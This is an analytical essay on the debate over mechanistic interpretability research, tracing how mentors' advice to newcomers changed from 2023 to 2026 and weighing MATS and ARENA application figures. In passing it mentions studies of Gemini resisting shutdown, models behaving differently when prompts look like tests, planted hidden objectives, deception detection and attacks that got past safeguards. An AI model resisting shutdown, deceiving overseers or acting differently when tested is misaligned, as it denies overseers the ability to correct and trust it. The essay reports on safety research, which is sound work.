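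Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend that researchers keep looking inside models but work from the top down, using representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. This involves looking for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthening or suppressing them. In practice it is close to linear probes and steering, the methods Google DeepMind tells researchers to try first. Hendrycks and Hiscott ask the field to scale down bottom-up work and plan as if it will fail, while allowing some exploration to continue.

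*The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability*, which is older than both critiques, answers the argument from complexity by pointing out that neuroscientists have made progress without complete access to the brain. Goodfire later made much the same point about biologists. In 1953, the neuroscientists James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats were rewarded by electrical stimulation of certain brain regions, and later researchers found such regions in every vertebrate they tested. This is a good reason to think that complex systems can have parts that people can find and use. However, Olds and Milner worked with whole regions and could not explain what the individual neurons did, so their success supports Hendrycks's top-down approach at least as much as it supports reverse-engineering.

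### Practical influence, mostly outside safety

Christopher Potts disputes the claim that interpretability has produced nothing useful. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* he gives several examples of practical influence:

- The discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, which are an alternative to transformers.
- The discovery of register tokens, which are extra tokens in a model's input, improved transformers that process images.
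- Researchers who studied how transformers represent word order found better ways to encode it, which helped models to handle very long texts.

Potts defines interpretability broadly enough to include informal analysis guided by intuition, which makes his case easier to argue. But induction heads are a standard example of a circuit, so at least some of the influence comes from the kind of research the critics have in mind.

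All three examples made models more capable. The 2023 post also cites the benefit from induction heads, but as evidence that interpretability may do harm by speeding up AI development. Potts's examples are therefore good evidence that the research is useful, but not that it reduces risk.

Potts thinks interpretability has not yet come close to making AI safer, and that most gains have come from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and good software design. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, its developers noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, they did not need to find a circuit. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment. He also advises the field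 to diversify away from AI safety.

He wrote this in August 2025, and Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year is closer to the success story he was missing. Nanda had argued in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* that adding value for earlier transformative systems would be enough to justify investment in interpretability, even if it did nothing to make superintelligence safer. The audit suggests that the research can meet this fairly low bar, but it doesn't show how many people should be doing it.

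### Whether too many people chose it

The strongest figures in the 2023 post are about beginners. At the end of that year's ARENA, an advanced AI safety training programme, 14 of the 16 research projects were about interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. The interpretability streams at MATS were among the hardest to get into, and the author thought some people worked hard to get a place, were disappointed and lost their motivation.

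The author calls interpretability a honeypot because it is very good at attracting technical people to AI safety. The author argues that most of them would probably do more good in another area unless they have an unusual talent for interpretability, and suggests technical work that supports regulation, tests for dangerous capabilities, and explaining AI risks to the public.

Whether 14 out of 16 is too many depends on how much one more person would add in each area. Suppose that every doubling of the people in an area adds the same amount of value. Then an area with $n$ people has a value of $w \ln n$, where $w$ measures how promising the area is, and one more person adds about $w/n$. Moving someone from interpretability to other work would make no difference only if

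$$\frac{w_{\text{interp}}}{14} = \frac{w_{\text{other}}}{2}$$

so interpretability would have to be seven times as promising as all the other areas together. Hardly anyone would defend that.

But end-of-course projects are partly exercises, and students may choose a topic because it suits a few weeks' work. The figures for hackathons and MATS show what people wanted to do, which can differ a lot from what they ended up doing. A stream with many applicants has only as many places as its mentors offer. The author was also less confident that too many senior researchers worked on interpretability.

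One of the post's strongest opponents called interpretability "our clear best bet" for a more principled understanding of deep learning, but still agreed, because of the numbers, that junior researchers were probably giving it too much weight. Another commenter agreed that people who could do either good interpretability or good conceptual work should choose conceptual work, but added that research effort doesn't transfer freely between fields, since someone who is good at experiments on neural networks may not be much use in policy.

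Estimates of how crowded the field is also depend on how broadly people define it. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022) compared research areas by importance, neglectedness and tractability. It gave "transparency" top marks for importance and the lowest marks for the other two, because the area already had a large community and plenty of funding but had not met its own goals. Nanda's estimate of 30 to 50 people, made a year later, covered only mechanistic interpretability. Both descriptions can be right, since transparency includes the much larger academic and government-funded effort to explain machine learning. A newcomer who cared about neglectedness would have received opposite advice depending on which group the adviser counted.

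When Google DeepMind announced its pivot in 2025, Hendrycks thanked Nanda in the comments for pivoting openly, when most people do it quietly. He wrote that he had been sceptical of interpretability for years and had therefore left it out of a 2021 paper on unsolved problems in machine learning safety. He thought the AI safety community should reflect on why a single approach had dominated for so long and on its "genius worship culture", in which he named Olah as the admired figure. He called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He was surprised that many readers disagreed with his comment.

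Hendrycks deserves credit for putting his doubts in writing years earlier, though he doubted interpretability as a whole and didn't predict that sparse autoencoders in particular would often do worse than simpler methods. At least one of his doubts now looks too pessimistic. In the 2022 post, one example of a goal the area had failed to meet was finding a function that someone had deliberately planted in a model. Three teams found a planted objective in Anthropic's 2025 experiment, although it's unclear how much interpretability helped them.

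His explanation, deference, is plausible because so much of what beginners read came from Olah's group or from Nanda, but other explanations fit just as well. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that people with a mathematical background like the idea of a complete explanation. The 2023 post's author remembers wanting to use a background in maths and machine learning, and choosing interpretability without asking many questions. The field was also easy to enter.

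Some people were persuaded by an argument. One reader of the radical optimism essay, who had spent a few months weighing research directions, said its comparison with neuroscience did more than anything else to convince them of interpretability's potential. To find out how common deference was, someone would have to ask newcomers why they chose the field, preferably before the disappointing results gave them a reason to remember their reasons differently.

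### What beginners learn from it

The 2023 post also argues that interpretability makes people feel they understand more than they do. Its author recalls spending five hours studying how induction heads work and coming away with a false sense of having learned a lot about models. Interpretability results can also mislead experts, as the BERT neuron did.

A related complaint is that people judge interpretability results by a more generous standard than other work. In 2023, researchers found attacks that got past the safeguards of leading language models, without interpreting the models' internals. The author suspects that the safety community would have been wildly enthusiastic if interpretability researchers had produced the same attacks. A beginner who learns to value a result because it involves a model's internals will be slow to ask whether a prompt could have achieved the same thing.

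Google DeepMind's team made a similar mistake with reconstruction scores in 2024, which is good evidence that the habit exists. But these were experienced researchers, so the habit isn't specifically a problem with how beginners learn. And the critics don't show that newcomers to other areas of AI safety learn better habits. Someone who starts with behavioural tests can also overinterpret a striking transcript, as the competing accounts of shutdown resistance show.

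The usual reply is that the skills transfer. In its pivot post, Google DeepMind claims that interpretability researchers have developed skills, tools and tastes that carry over to important problems beyond reverse-engineering. Its own team, for example, went from training sparse autoencoders to working out why Gemini resisted shutdown. The shutdown work required a willingness to test a frightening explanation against a boring one, as good experiments on circuits do.

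This shows that experienced interpretability researchers can do other safety work well. It is weaker evidence about a student who spends two months labelling latents and then leaves, or about whether that student would have learned more by designing evaluations instead. A fair comparison would train similar beginners in each area for equally long, give them all an unfamiliar safety problem, and have judges score their work without knowing who had which training. If the interpretability group skipped the simple baseline more often, the critics would be right about the habits, and adding baselines to the training would be an obvious first remedy.

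## How the advice to newcomers changed

Google DeepMind announced its pivot in December 2025, but people who applied to work with Neel Nanda had been reading parts of it since February. Nanda supervises newcomers through MATS, and when he opens applications he often tells candidates which problems he would like them to work on. His calls for applications are a dated record of what a prominent mentor asked of beginners, so there is no need to rely on memories of what researchers used to promise.

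### Nanda's calls for applicants

MATS's *AI Interpretability*, a late-2024 page for applicants, shows what newcomers were told earlier. It describes Nanda's team as "focusing on reverse-engineering the algorithms learned by neural networks", so that people could tell a helpful model from one that only acts helpful until it can take power. Nanda wanted applicants who ran experiments instead of reading for months, doubted their own results, and preferred a small rigorous claim to a bold one.

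His entry doesn't mention sparse autoencoders, but other mentors' entries do. Arthur Conmy, who worked with Nanda at Google DeepMind, used them a lot, though his students didn't have to. Lee Sharkey, then at the safety organisation Apollo Research, had mainly wanted to supervise work on the methods themselves. He now thought sparse autoencoders had improved enough that he was equally happy for students to apply them to networks of practical importance.

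In February 2025 Nanda told applicants that sparse autoencoders had been his main interest in previous rounds, but that he was now less excited about them. He still thought they were cool and would supervise projects on them, but called them "unlikely to be a silver bullet". Many of the projects he suggested looked for faults in the method, such as latents that don't match the right concepts or labels that are too general. He also noted that the usual automatic scores for labels were worryingly high on models with random weights. Such models have learned nothing, so a high score can't be good evidence that researchers have understood something a model learned. He answered "not really" on whether sparse autoencoders make good probes or can help a model unlearn a concept, and "kinda" on whether they are useful for steering.

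Sparse autoencoders were one of six areas in that call, and reasoning models came first. The call also covered model diffing (finding out what changed in a model during further training), behaviour relevant to safety, and basic assumptions such as whether superposition is real. For people who wanted to do something useful, Nanda suggested picking a task that they could define without mentioning interpretability, then trying to beat ordinary methods in a reasonably fair comparison. He preferred tasks relevant to safety but would accept any verifiable task that wasn't too contrived. Nanda was therefore already insisting on baselines ten months before the pivot post, but he did not yet require people to start from a safety goal.

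The advice changed partly because of disappointment with sparse autoencoders, but also because reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's r1 were new and researchers understood very little about them. Even a mentor who still had complete faith in sparse autoencoders might have put reasoning models at the top of the list.

By August, Nanda was "fairly pessimistic" about complete reverse-engineering. He was excited about model biology, which studies a model's high-level properties as a biologist studies an organism, and about applied work that rigorously does something useful. He still took basic science projects but set a higher bar for them. He considered sparse autoencoders useful, but thought people could easily waste effort on them when a simpler method would do as well or better, and he told applicants to try the obvious approach first. Yet three of the five past projects he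 highlighted as successes involved sparse autoencoders or transcoders, a close relative.

Applications for the next cohort were due on 23 December 2025. MATS advertised it on a mailing list for discrete mathematicians, in Ha's (2025) *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, which gives the dates and format but doesn't mention interpretability. MATS's *Summer 2026* says that Nanda's stream would identify what stands between the present and where people want to be by the time AGI arrives, then choose the problems that researchers can study on today's models. Students may study a model's internals in depth or use "simpler black box methods", which examine only the model's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning. MATS's *Neel Nanda*, which now lists the Winter 2027 cohort, describes the stream in the same words.

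| Document | Aim | Recommended problems | Place of sparse autoencoders | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 page | Reverse-engineer the algorithms that models learn | None listed | Not in Nanda's entry, though he later called them his main interest in earlier rounds | A small, rigorous claim |
| February 2025 call | Several, from basic science to practical use | Reasoning models, flaws in sparse autoencoders, model diffing, safety-relevant behaviour | Welcome, but no silver bullet | For practical projects, beating ordinary methods on a real task |
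| August 2025 call | Understand models' high-level properties, or do something useful | Model biology and applied work | A tool that people often don't need | Teaching Nanda something new, with evidence for and against it |
| December 2025 call and 2026 stream page | Find and tackle what stands in the way of a good outcome by AGI | Detecting deception, explaining worrying actions, stopping models from recognising tests | Not mentioned | None stated, but the problem must matter for AGI and be feasible on today's models |

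Nanda was open to some black-box work before the 2026 page. In February 2025 he wrote that reasoning models were so little studied that he would be excited by rigorous black-box investigations of them. He later extended this exception to models in general. MATS's *Neel Nanda* now lists him under both interpretability and "AI Control and Monitoring", while a copy of the page from another cohort lists only interpretability.

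MATS dates his growing pessimism about the ambitious approach to mid-2024. If that is right, the late 2024 page described his work in a way he had already begun to doubt. Programme pages go out of date, and researchers often change their minds before they have anything definite to announce. But the mid-2024 date is a later recollection, whereas the February call shows what he told applicants at the time.

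### The September 2025 guide and interview

Nanda updated his guide for beginners in early September 2025. He still considered mechanistic interpretability one of the most exciting research areas, in his "incredibly biased opinion". He gave much the same practical reasons as in 2023, mainly that beginners could start easily and get quick results. But he also wrote that the dream of completely reverse-engineering a model into something people can understand seemed "basically doomed".

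These opinions are compatible, because he thinks partial understanding can be useful and had become more confident that it would be. Still, a reader who remembered the earlier promise would notice that the reason for excitement about the field had changed.

The guide sets out three stages. Beginners spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that they take on more serious work in sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each sprint they should move on unless the project looks very promising.

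Nanda lists four essential techniques: using sparse autoencoders, using linear probes, looking at the texts that most strongly activate part of a model, and activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Beginners need to write code that uses a sparse autoencoder but don't have to train one. Nanda explained patching to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, with a question about which sport someone plays. A researcher runs the model on the question about Babe Ruth but replaces the activations in one part of it with those from the same question about Michael Jordan. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part carries the relevant knowledge.

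Nanda warns about fads only later in the guide, where he says the field was then at "the tail end" of one for incremental research on sparse autoencoders. He means papers, including some of his own, that slightly improve the architecture, show that the method can be applied to something, or pick a task and see what happens. He thinks such work made sense when each new result might have shown that the method would transform the field. He doesn't discourage people from using sparse autoencoders to explore a mystery, comparing them with other methods, or trying substantially different ways to build a dictionary. He objects only to using a sparse autoencoder for some task just to see what happens, unless someone has a good argument for doing so.

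The guide's author deliberately placed this warning after the section on throwaway projects, because beginners shouldn't worry about being original. That order makes sense for teaching, but a student who stops after the first month will have learned sparse autoencoders as one of the field's four core methods without hearing that he considers the area oversubscribed.

Nanda's 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in July and released in September, deals more directly with whether to join the field at all. He said he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" to seeing a high chance that it would be a medium one. He wasn't sure that the expected value of joining had fallen much. As an invented example, a 5% chance of a benefit worth 100 and a 50% chance of a benefit worth 10 both have an expected value of 5. Someone who cares only about expected value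 should be indifferent between them, but a newcomer who joined for the chance to solve the problem outright would now be working toward a likelier but smaller benefit.

Nanda also said that interpretability was likely to attract more than its share of people, because it is "a bit of a nerd snipe" (clever people find its puzzles hard to resist) and has better educational resources than newer areas such as AI control, which tries to keep models from causing harm even if they are misaligned. He thought people without a particular preference should probably choose a more neglected area. But he also thought AI safety people worry too much about neglectedness and overestimate how easily someone can move between subfields. He expected to be much less effective elsewhere himself, because he finds interpretability problems pretty and needs quick feedback to stay motivated.

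Wiblin doubted that many 19- or 20-year-olds could be very talented at interpretability but less suited to control or other empirical safety work. Nanda had no experimental data, but his intuition was that the best junior researchers are far better than good ones, and that it's unclear how much of that advantage carries over to other fields. Some are driven and flexible enough to do well almost anywhere, while others depend on fast experiments. Wiblin's doubt is reasonable for people who haven't done research yet. If most of them have no strong preference, the advice to go elsewhere applies to most of them, even though it sounds like an exception.

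Nanda answered that people should try several things and apply widely. He gave similar advice to a reader of the guide who was worried about how long to spend choosing a research area before learning the basics. He wrote that many people new to interpretability spend a weekend on a small project when they apply to his programme, and that this teaches them more about whether they want to do it than reading would. But interpretability is unusually easy to try in a weekend, so people who test their fit with whatever is easiest will often start there, and those who enjoy it may never try control. Nanda himself warned in the interview that people can easily learn only about interpretability and never consider another area.

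### A beginner's first project

In 2023 a newcomer might have started by building a tiny GPT-2 or labelling latents. The 2025 guide keeps much of this approach. Beginners still write a small transformer from scratch, and they practise the four techniques on GPT-2 Small.

One of the guide's suggested exercises makes a language model sound happier. The student has another model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs all of them through GPT-2 Small and records the activations at a middle layer. If $a(h_i)$ is the average activation for the $i$-th happy prompt and $a(s_i)$ the average for the $i$-th sad one, the steering vector is

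$$v = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32} a(h_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32} a(s_i)$$

The student then replaces each activation $a$ with $a + \alpha v$ while the model writes, and asks a language model to rate how happy the text seems. Nanda warns that the strength $\alpha$ matters a lot, so students should try many values. They should also leave out the first token of each prompt, because its activation is often unusually large and would distort the averages.

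This exercise is a better first lesson than labelling latents in one respect: the student can measure whether the happiness score rises, whereas a label can sound convincing and still be wrong, as it was for the "French contract" latent. But the exercise doesn't ask the student to try telling the model to be cheerful. That comparison would be uninformative on GPT-2 Small, which doesn't follow instructions well, but on a newer chat model the prompt could easily work better. A student who repeated the exercise on such a model, with a prompt as the baseline, would learn the habit that the DeepMind team later recommended.

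In the pivot post of December 2025, the same team holds research on toy and tiny models to a higher standard. This is consistent with the guide if GPT-2 Small is only for practice. The guide already recommended the Qwen3 family as a good default, because it comes in many sizes and its models can answer with or without written reasoning. The higher standard makes it harder, though, to turn a practice project into a publishable one. In 2023 someone who had learned the basics on a tiny model could go on to publish research about tiny models, but a student who wants to work with Nanda's team now has to explain why such a result would matter for a larger model.

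In the February call, Nanda wrote that the most interesting behaviour tends to appear in the largest models, such as Llama 405B, but he advised people without experience not to run that model themselves. As a compromise, he suggested small reasoning models trained to imitate r1, such as one with 1.5 billion parameters.

One project he suggested needs no access to activations. The student takes a hard maths problem that a model solved after long written reasoning, and tests whether the model made steady progress or kept guessing until it happened on the key idea. They keep the first few lines of the reasoning, have the model write the rest many times, and count how often it reaches the right answer. Then they keep a few more lines and repeat.

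Suppose the model succeeds 30% of the time from the beginning. If it was guessing, the rate should stay near 30% until the line with the key idea and then jump, perhaps to 90%. If it was making steady progress, the rate should climb gradually. With 20 attempts at each point, a measured rate of 30% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so small differences may be due to chance. With 100 attempts, the standard error falls to about 5 points.

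A student can still get this wrong by averaging the results over 50 problems. If the jump comes at line 8 in one problem and line 31 in another, the average will climb smoothly even though the results for individual problems don't, and the student might conclude that the model makes steady progress. To avoid this, the student has to look at the problems one at a time. The project uses the sceptical habits that Nanda had always asked for, although it doesn't involve studying neurons or latents.

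A commenter on the February call thought almost anyone could get started on such experiments. The programme itself is harder to enter. In August, applicants had to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on a research problem of their choice, plus up to two hours on a summary. Around 32 would get five weeks of paid online work, and around eight of those would continue for twelve weeks in person, working in pairs with a weekly check-in. Nanda said the median participant rated the online phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, so he doesn't consider it wasted time for those who go no further.

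He also reported that five of the eight scholars in one 2025 cohort had started with minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability and were doing "fantastically". Halfway through, some had helped to explain why training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in general. This is the mentor's own account, in an advertisement for the next round. It is believable, but the eight had come through a demanding selection, and people new to interpretability can have plenty of experience in machine learning or programming. The claim shows that the new projects are open to talented outsiders, but not that a typical beginner would do as well.

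### What beginners gain and lose

Beginners benefit most from finding out early that an idea doesn't work. Someone who tries to beat a prompt or a linear probe may know within days that they've failed, which they couldn't learn from a reconstruction score. The methods also require few resources. A student who studies written reasoning may need only a small open model or access to a larger one.

Early feedback will often be disappointing because the simple method works better. Nanda tells beginners that he thinks well of people who publish careful negative results and poorly of people who exaggerate their results. This is good advice, but it is safe to follow only if hiring managers and conference reviewers agree with him. A beginner without a track record risks more than he does by publishing a negative result.

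The loss of intellectual appeal is harder to measure, but Nanda's career illustrates it. In one project that inspired him, he studied the weights of a small network trained to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, and found that it had learned an "unexpectedly beautiful algorithm" based on Fourier transforms. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, he called himself a big convert to probes, "a really simple, really boring technique" that works. A mathematically minded student drawn to the field by the first project might well look elsewhere after hearing about probes.

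That may be a good thing if the student was drawn only by the beauty and would have done more good in another field. But curiosity also keeps people going through the months when nothing works. One reader of the guide, who was too busy with children to apply, planned to keep learning simply because it was "super fun and interesting". Nanda's newer lists also include problems that would probably interest someone who likes puzzles, such as a model that behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test.

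Accepting black-box methods also makes the field less distinct. In late 2024 Nanda said mechanistic interpretability differed from more conventional kinds in its strong focus on a model's internals, and he still defined it that way in the 2025 interview. But a student in his stream can now spend a summer reading and editing a model's written reasoning, which researchers in evaluations or AI control might also do. When a reader of the guide asked what "mechanistic" really meant, Nanda replied that the definition had drifted. He cares both whether work uses internals and whether it is rigorous, but treats these as separate questions.

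If the fields overlap, a newcomer who chooses the wrong one at 20 has made a smaller mistake, because someone who learns to test explanations of a model's behaviour in one can use that skill in the other. But the overlap also makes the advice about neglected fields harder to follow, since a person who moves from black-box interpretability to evaluations may end up doing much the same work. Interpretability is also harder to explain than when its researchers could say "we look inside the model", because "we use whatever works" could describe most of AI safety.

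### Whether other mentors and courses changed too

Conmy's advice moved in the same direction as Nanda's. In late 2024 he wanted original ways to scale interpretability, or evidence that working with a model's internals helps with tasks such as catching jailbreaks. His 2026 stream, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, evaluates interpretability techniques on present and future safety problems, which can mean comparing them with baselines. He suggests work on reasoning models, strange behaviour in ordinary models, and model organisms. He does not include sparse autoencoders in these suggestions, though his biography mentions them.

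This is weak evidence of a change across the field, because Conmy is Nanda's former colleague and was already interested in practical tests in 2024. He also interviews people from Nanda's research sprint whom Nanda doesn't take on. But Conmy has since moved to Anthropic, so the approach has at least spread beyond Google DeepMind.

Sharkey also gave up sparse autoencoders but kept the ambitious goal. Now at Goodfire, he and his colleague Lucius Bushnaq run a stream whose projects should "primarily be aimed at improving methods for reverse engineering neural networks", according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*. He says that most such work has used sparse dictionaries, and that their various problems led his team to develop parameter decomposition. He admits that this method has gaps too. Nanda, by contrast, responded to much the same failures by lowering his hopes of reverse engineering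 networks completely.

The ambitious stream has also become harder for a complete beginner to join. MATS asks for some demonstrated experience of mechanistic interpretability or something very close to it, though it may excuse exceptional candidates. It also looks for mathematics beyond the basics, such as group theory and compressed sensing, and for experience with large codebases. MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, a version of the page for another cohort, has the same research aim but doesn't require previous interpretability experience. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit seeking a theoretical way to explain what networks do, likewise wanted people with a strong maths background for MATS's summer 2026 programme. Newcomers can still pursue the old goal, but with these mentors they need more preparation than Nanda asked of beginners in 2023.

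Anthropic's advice to newcomers hardly changed. It runs a fellowship that pays people to work on safety research with its staff. When it announced a pilot for 10 to 15 fellows in 2024, it first listed adversarial robustness, dangerous capability evaluations and scalable oversight, which means supervising models on tasks that people find hard to check. It listed interpretability further down, with the aim of understanding models' internal workings well enough "to enable more targeted interventions and safety measures". In 2026 Anthropic gave its interpretability research almost exactly the same mission.

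Anthropic's fellowship never promised newcomers complete understanding, even while Amodei was publicly urging researchers to join the field and build a scanner for models. By 2026 it had taken more than 200 fellows. Anthropic doesn't require applicants to have a PhD, published papers or previous machine learning experience. Mechanistic interpretability was one of six safety areas it listed, alongside AI security and model welfare, and the featured interpretability project was a tool for making attribution graphs. These graphs use latents from a model related to the sparse autoencoder, so newcomers at Anthropic could still work with learned dictionaries. Nanda exempted this kind of research from his warning about fads because he thought it was not yet exhausted.

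Interpretability is also one option among many in the largest shared stream at MATS, where researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organisations pitch projects to students. The summer 2026 description lists "model internals" after AI control, scalable oversight and model organisms. Students have about a week to try out projects before they state their preferences. This trial week may do more than advice to prevent a premature choice, because a student can compare an interpretability project with a control project while both mentors are there to answer questions.

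Academic researchers gave more varied advice. Bau defended curiosity, and Potts wanted the field to diversify away from AI safety. Neither was telling students to judge every project by its use for AGI safety. Nanda still recommended Bau's group at Northeastern University to 80,000 Hours listeners, along with Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas's lab at Harvard. He evidently doesn't think newcomers have to learn the pragmatic approach from someone who already follows it. He also said that some researchers should continue with ambitious work, and objected only that the current share was too high.

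Introductory courses are further removed from the dispute. BlueDot Impact published the one-week replication of the shutdown experiments, a black-box project of the kind Nanda's stream now accepts, but this is an example of what a newcomer can do rather than advice about which field to enter. The interview on 80,000 Hours brought Nanda's more modest hopes to people choosing careers, though the advice was his and not an official recommendation from the organisation. In both the guide and the interview, Nanda still sends beginners to ARENA, whose students overwhelmingly chose interpretability projects in 2023, to learn the basics from its coding tutorials. A student who follows his advice therefore still spends the first weeks building a transformer and learning to examine its internals.

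## Whether the number or kind of newcomers changed

Mentors changed what they asked of newcomers between 2024 and 2026, but their advice can't show how newcomers responded. Fewer people may have chosen interpretability. Or as many may have chosen it but with different aims, such as building a useful monitor instead of understanding a whole network. Or similar people may have come for similar reasons but worked on different projects because mentors offered different ones.

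Finding out whether fewer people came would require counting the newcomers who chose interpretability, using the same definition before and after about March 2025, by which time Nanda had told applicants about his doubts. The figures from MATS, the training course ARENA and estimates of the field's size don't include such a count. They can still rule out some simple accounts of what happened, and they show how easily someone could blame the doubts for a decline that had another cause.

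### Applications to MATS

MATS (2026) analysed application records from five cohorts, summer 2024 to summer 2026, to help plan its next selection round. The analysis has no named author and isn't on the programme's website, so it should carry less weight than an official report. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues give figures for the preceding cohort in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*.

| Cohort | Applications | Participants | Interpretability |
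|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 44% of participants |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | about 90 | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 77 | 23% of participants |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | – |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | – | – |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 120 | 604 late-stage applicants |

MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, part of the 2026 analysis, gives application totals from summer 2024 onwards. Summer rounds attract more applications than the winter rounds on either side of them, so it's fairer to compare summers with summers. Applications rose by 23% from summer 2024 to summer 2025 and by 52% the year after. According to MATS, the summer 2026 round opened on 16 December 2025, about two weeks after Google DeepMind's pivot post. The doubts didn't stop a record number of people from applying to a programme in which interpretability was a major option.

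However, the number of applications can overstate the number of newcomers. MATS encourages rejected applicants to try again and says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times, so the same person can appear in several rows. The application procedure also changed. For winter 2026, MATS considered only people who had submitted at least one application to a specific stream, and the one for Nanda's stream alone took about 12 hours. In the summer 2026 round, people were counted once they completed a general form that took one or two hours. Some of them might not have finished the longer winter process.

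### The cut in interpretability places

The share of MATS participants working on interpretability fell from 44% to 23% in a year, or from about 28 people to 18, even though the programme grew from 63 participants to 77. The two percentages are defined slightly differently. The 44% comes from a reply under the retrospective and describes participants' research, whereas MATS calculated the 23% from the tracks it had assigned their mentors to. The drop is probably too large to be explained by this difference.

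MATS planned to give mechanistic interpretability a smaller share of its summer 2024 programme. Rocket and colleagues reported that 52% of talks at the end of the winter 2023–24 programme featured interpretability, and 37% featured mechanistic interpretability in particular. They thought mechanistic interpretability was over-represented, although it was still, in their words, "a strong interest among would-be scholars and mentors". So the programme reduced the supply of places in mechanistic interpretability, and the figures don't show that demand for them had fallen.

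Twelve advisers, including Nanda and Sharkey, rated the mentor applicants for winter 2024–25. MATS accepted 7 of the 24 applicants from interpretability, compared with 11 of the 18 from oversight and control. If Nanda already had private doubts by mid-2024, they could have influenced some ratings, but the plan to cut interpretability's share was older. The two percentages are therefore not enough to show that the disappointing tests caused the whole decline.

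### Counts and shares

A field's share of newcomers can fall while the number choosing it rises. Suppose, with invented figures, that a programme's applicants rise from 1,000 to 2,000 while the share who choose interpretability falls from 40% to 25%. The number of interpretability applicants still rises, from 400 to 500. A critic who said that interpretability had lost much of its appeal relative to other areas would be right, and so would a supporter who said that more people wanted to do it than before.

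Applications to MATS rose by a factor of about 1.52 between the summers of 2025 and 2026, so the number of interpretability applicants would have fallen only if their share had dropped to less than two-thirds of its earlier level. For example, a 40% share in 2025 (an invented figure) would have had to fall below about 26%.

### How new labels broke the series

Nobody can do this calculation with real shares, because MATS stopped using interpretability as a category. In July 2025 the programme's website still described a track for people who wanted to reverse-engineer neural networks. By the summer 2026 round, MATS had placed interpretability in a broad "Empirical" track with AI control and evaluations.

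In MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 1,683 of 2,203 applicants (76%) chose Empirical, with seven duplicates left out of the total. Applicants could choose several tracks, and on average they chose about 1.6. Someone who wanted only to study latents and someone who wanted only to test models for dangerous capabilities would both be counted under Empirical, and either might be counted under other tracks too. Comparing the 76% with an earlier figure for interpretability would therefore be meaningless. MATS now describes even its summer 2024 cohort using categories close to the later ones.

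The streams themselves continued, so someone with the application records could rebuild the old category by classifying each stream by subject. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* does this for summer 2026. It counts 604 late-stage applicants to at least one of eight interpretability streams, 699 to at least one of eleven streams on dangerous capabilities, and 627 to at least one of thirteen on control and oversight. Nanda's stream is missing because he runs a separate selection process.

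These groups overlap a lot. Their sizes add up to 1,930, but only 804 people reached the last stage according to one part of the analysis, or 1,059 according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*. Depending on which total is right, 57% or 75% of late-stage applicants applied to an interpretability stream. Either share is high for a field that had supposedly lost its appeal. But we don't know whether the share was higher in 2024, and some applicants may have added an interpretability stream to their list without wanting it very much.

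### ARENA and estimates of the field's size

ARENA received 571 applications for its May–June 2026 course, up from about 370 for the previous one. The number of people it teaches has hardly changed: 28 on its fifth course, 27 in autumn 2025, 29 on its seventh course and 26 in 2026. A count of its graduates therefore wouldn't show rising demand. The applications don't measure interest in interpretability alone, because ARENA also spends a week each on reinforcement learning and evaluations. The subjects of its end-of-course projects would be more informative, since they can be compared with a count from 2023.

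Estimates of how many people work in interpretability are even harder to compare, because they are based on different definitions of the field. Nanda guessed 30 to 50 in 2023, then told Wiblin in July 2025 that the field had grown to "a couple of hundred people". Goodfire guessed fewer than 150 full-time. *Other interpretability* gives 30 to 60 full-time equivalents, but only for work that fits no other interpretability category.

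They also estimated the field's size rather than how many people were joining it. For example, if a field of 200 people loses 40 a year and gains 80 in one year and 50 in the next, it grows to 240 and then to 250, even though recruitment has fallen by more than a third.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety research grew from about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. It assigns each organisation to one category, so all 40 people attributed to Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, while Nanda's team is counted in a miscellaneous category with the rest of Google DeepMind. It also assumes that every organisation always had its current number of staff. If an interpretability company had halved its staff in 2025, the estimate would have used the smaller number for every earlier year and shown no decline.

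The list of organisations includes six interpretability groups founded in 2024, among them Goodfire, but none of the five organisations founded in 2025 is listed as an interpretability group. This may be a sign of a change, but the numbers are very small, the 2025 count is incomplete, and founders often aren't newcomers.

### Whether different people came

Applicants' education is the closest thing to a long record of what kind of people came, but it also has problems. The share of MATS applicants with doctoral-level education rose from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2026, then apparently fell to 8% in summer 2026. The percentages for that last round add up to only 75%, compared with 98% or more in every other round. If most of the missing quarter had doctorates, the share did not fall. The analysis also concludes that the share with only a bachelor's degree has grown, although its table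 shows a fall from 44% to 35%. These figures are not specific to interpretability.

ARENA describes its 2026 participants as its most academically senior group so far. Twelve of the 26 had or were pursuing doctorates, in fields including neuroscience and particle physics, and there were fewer software engineers than before. But ARENA chose the 26 from 571 applicants, so the change may reflect how it selected people more than who applied.

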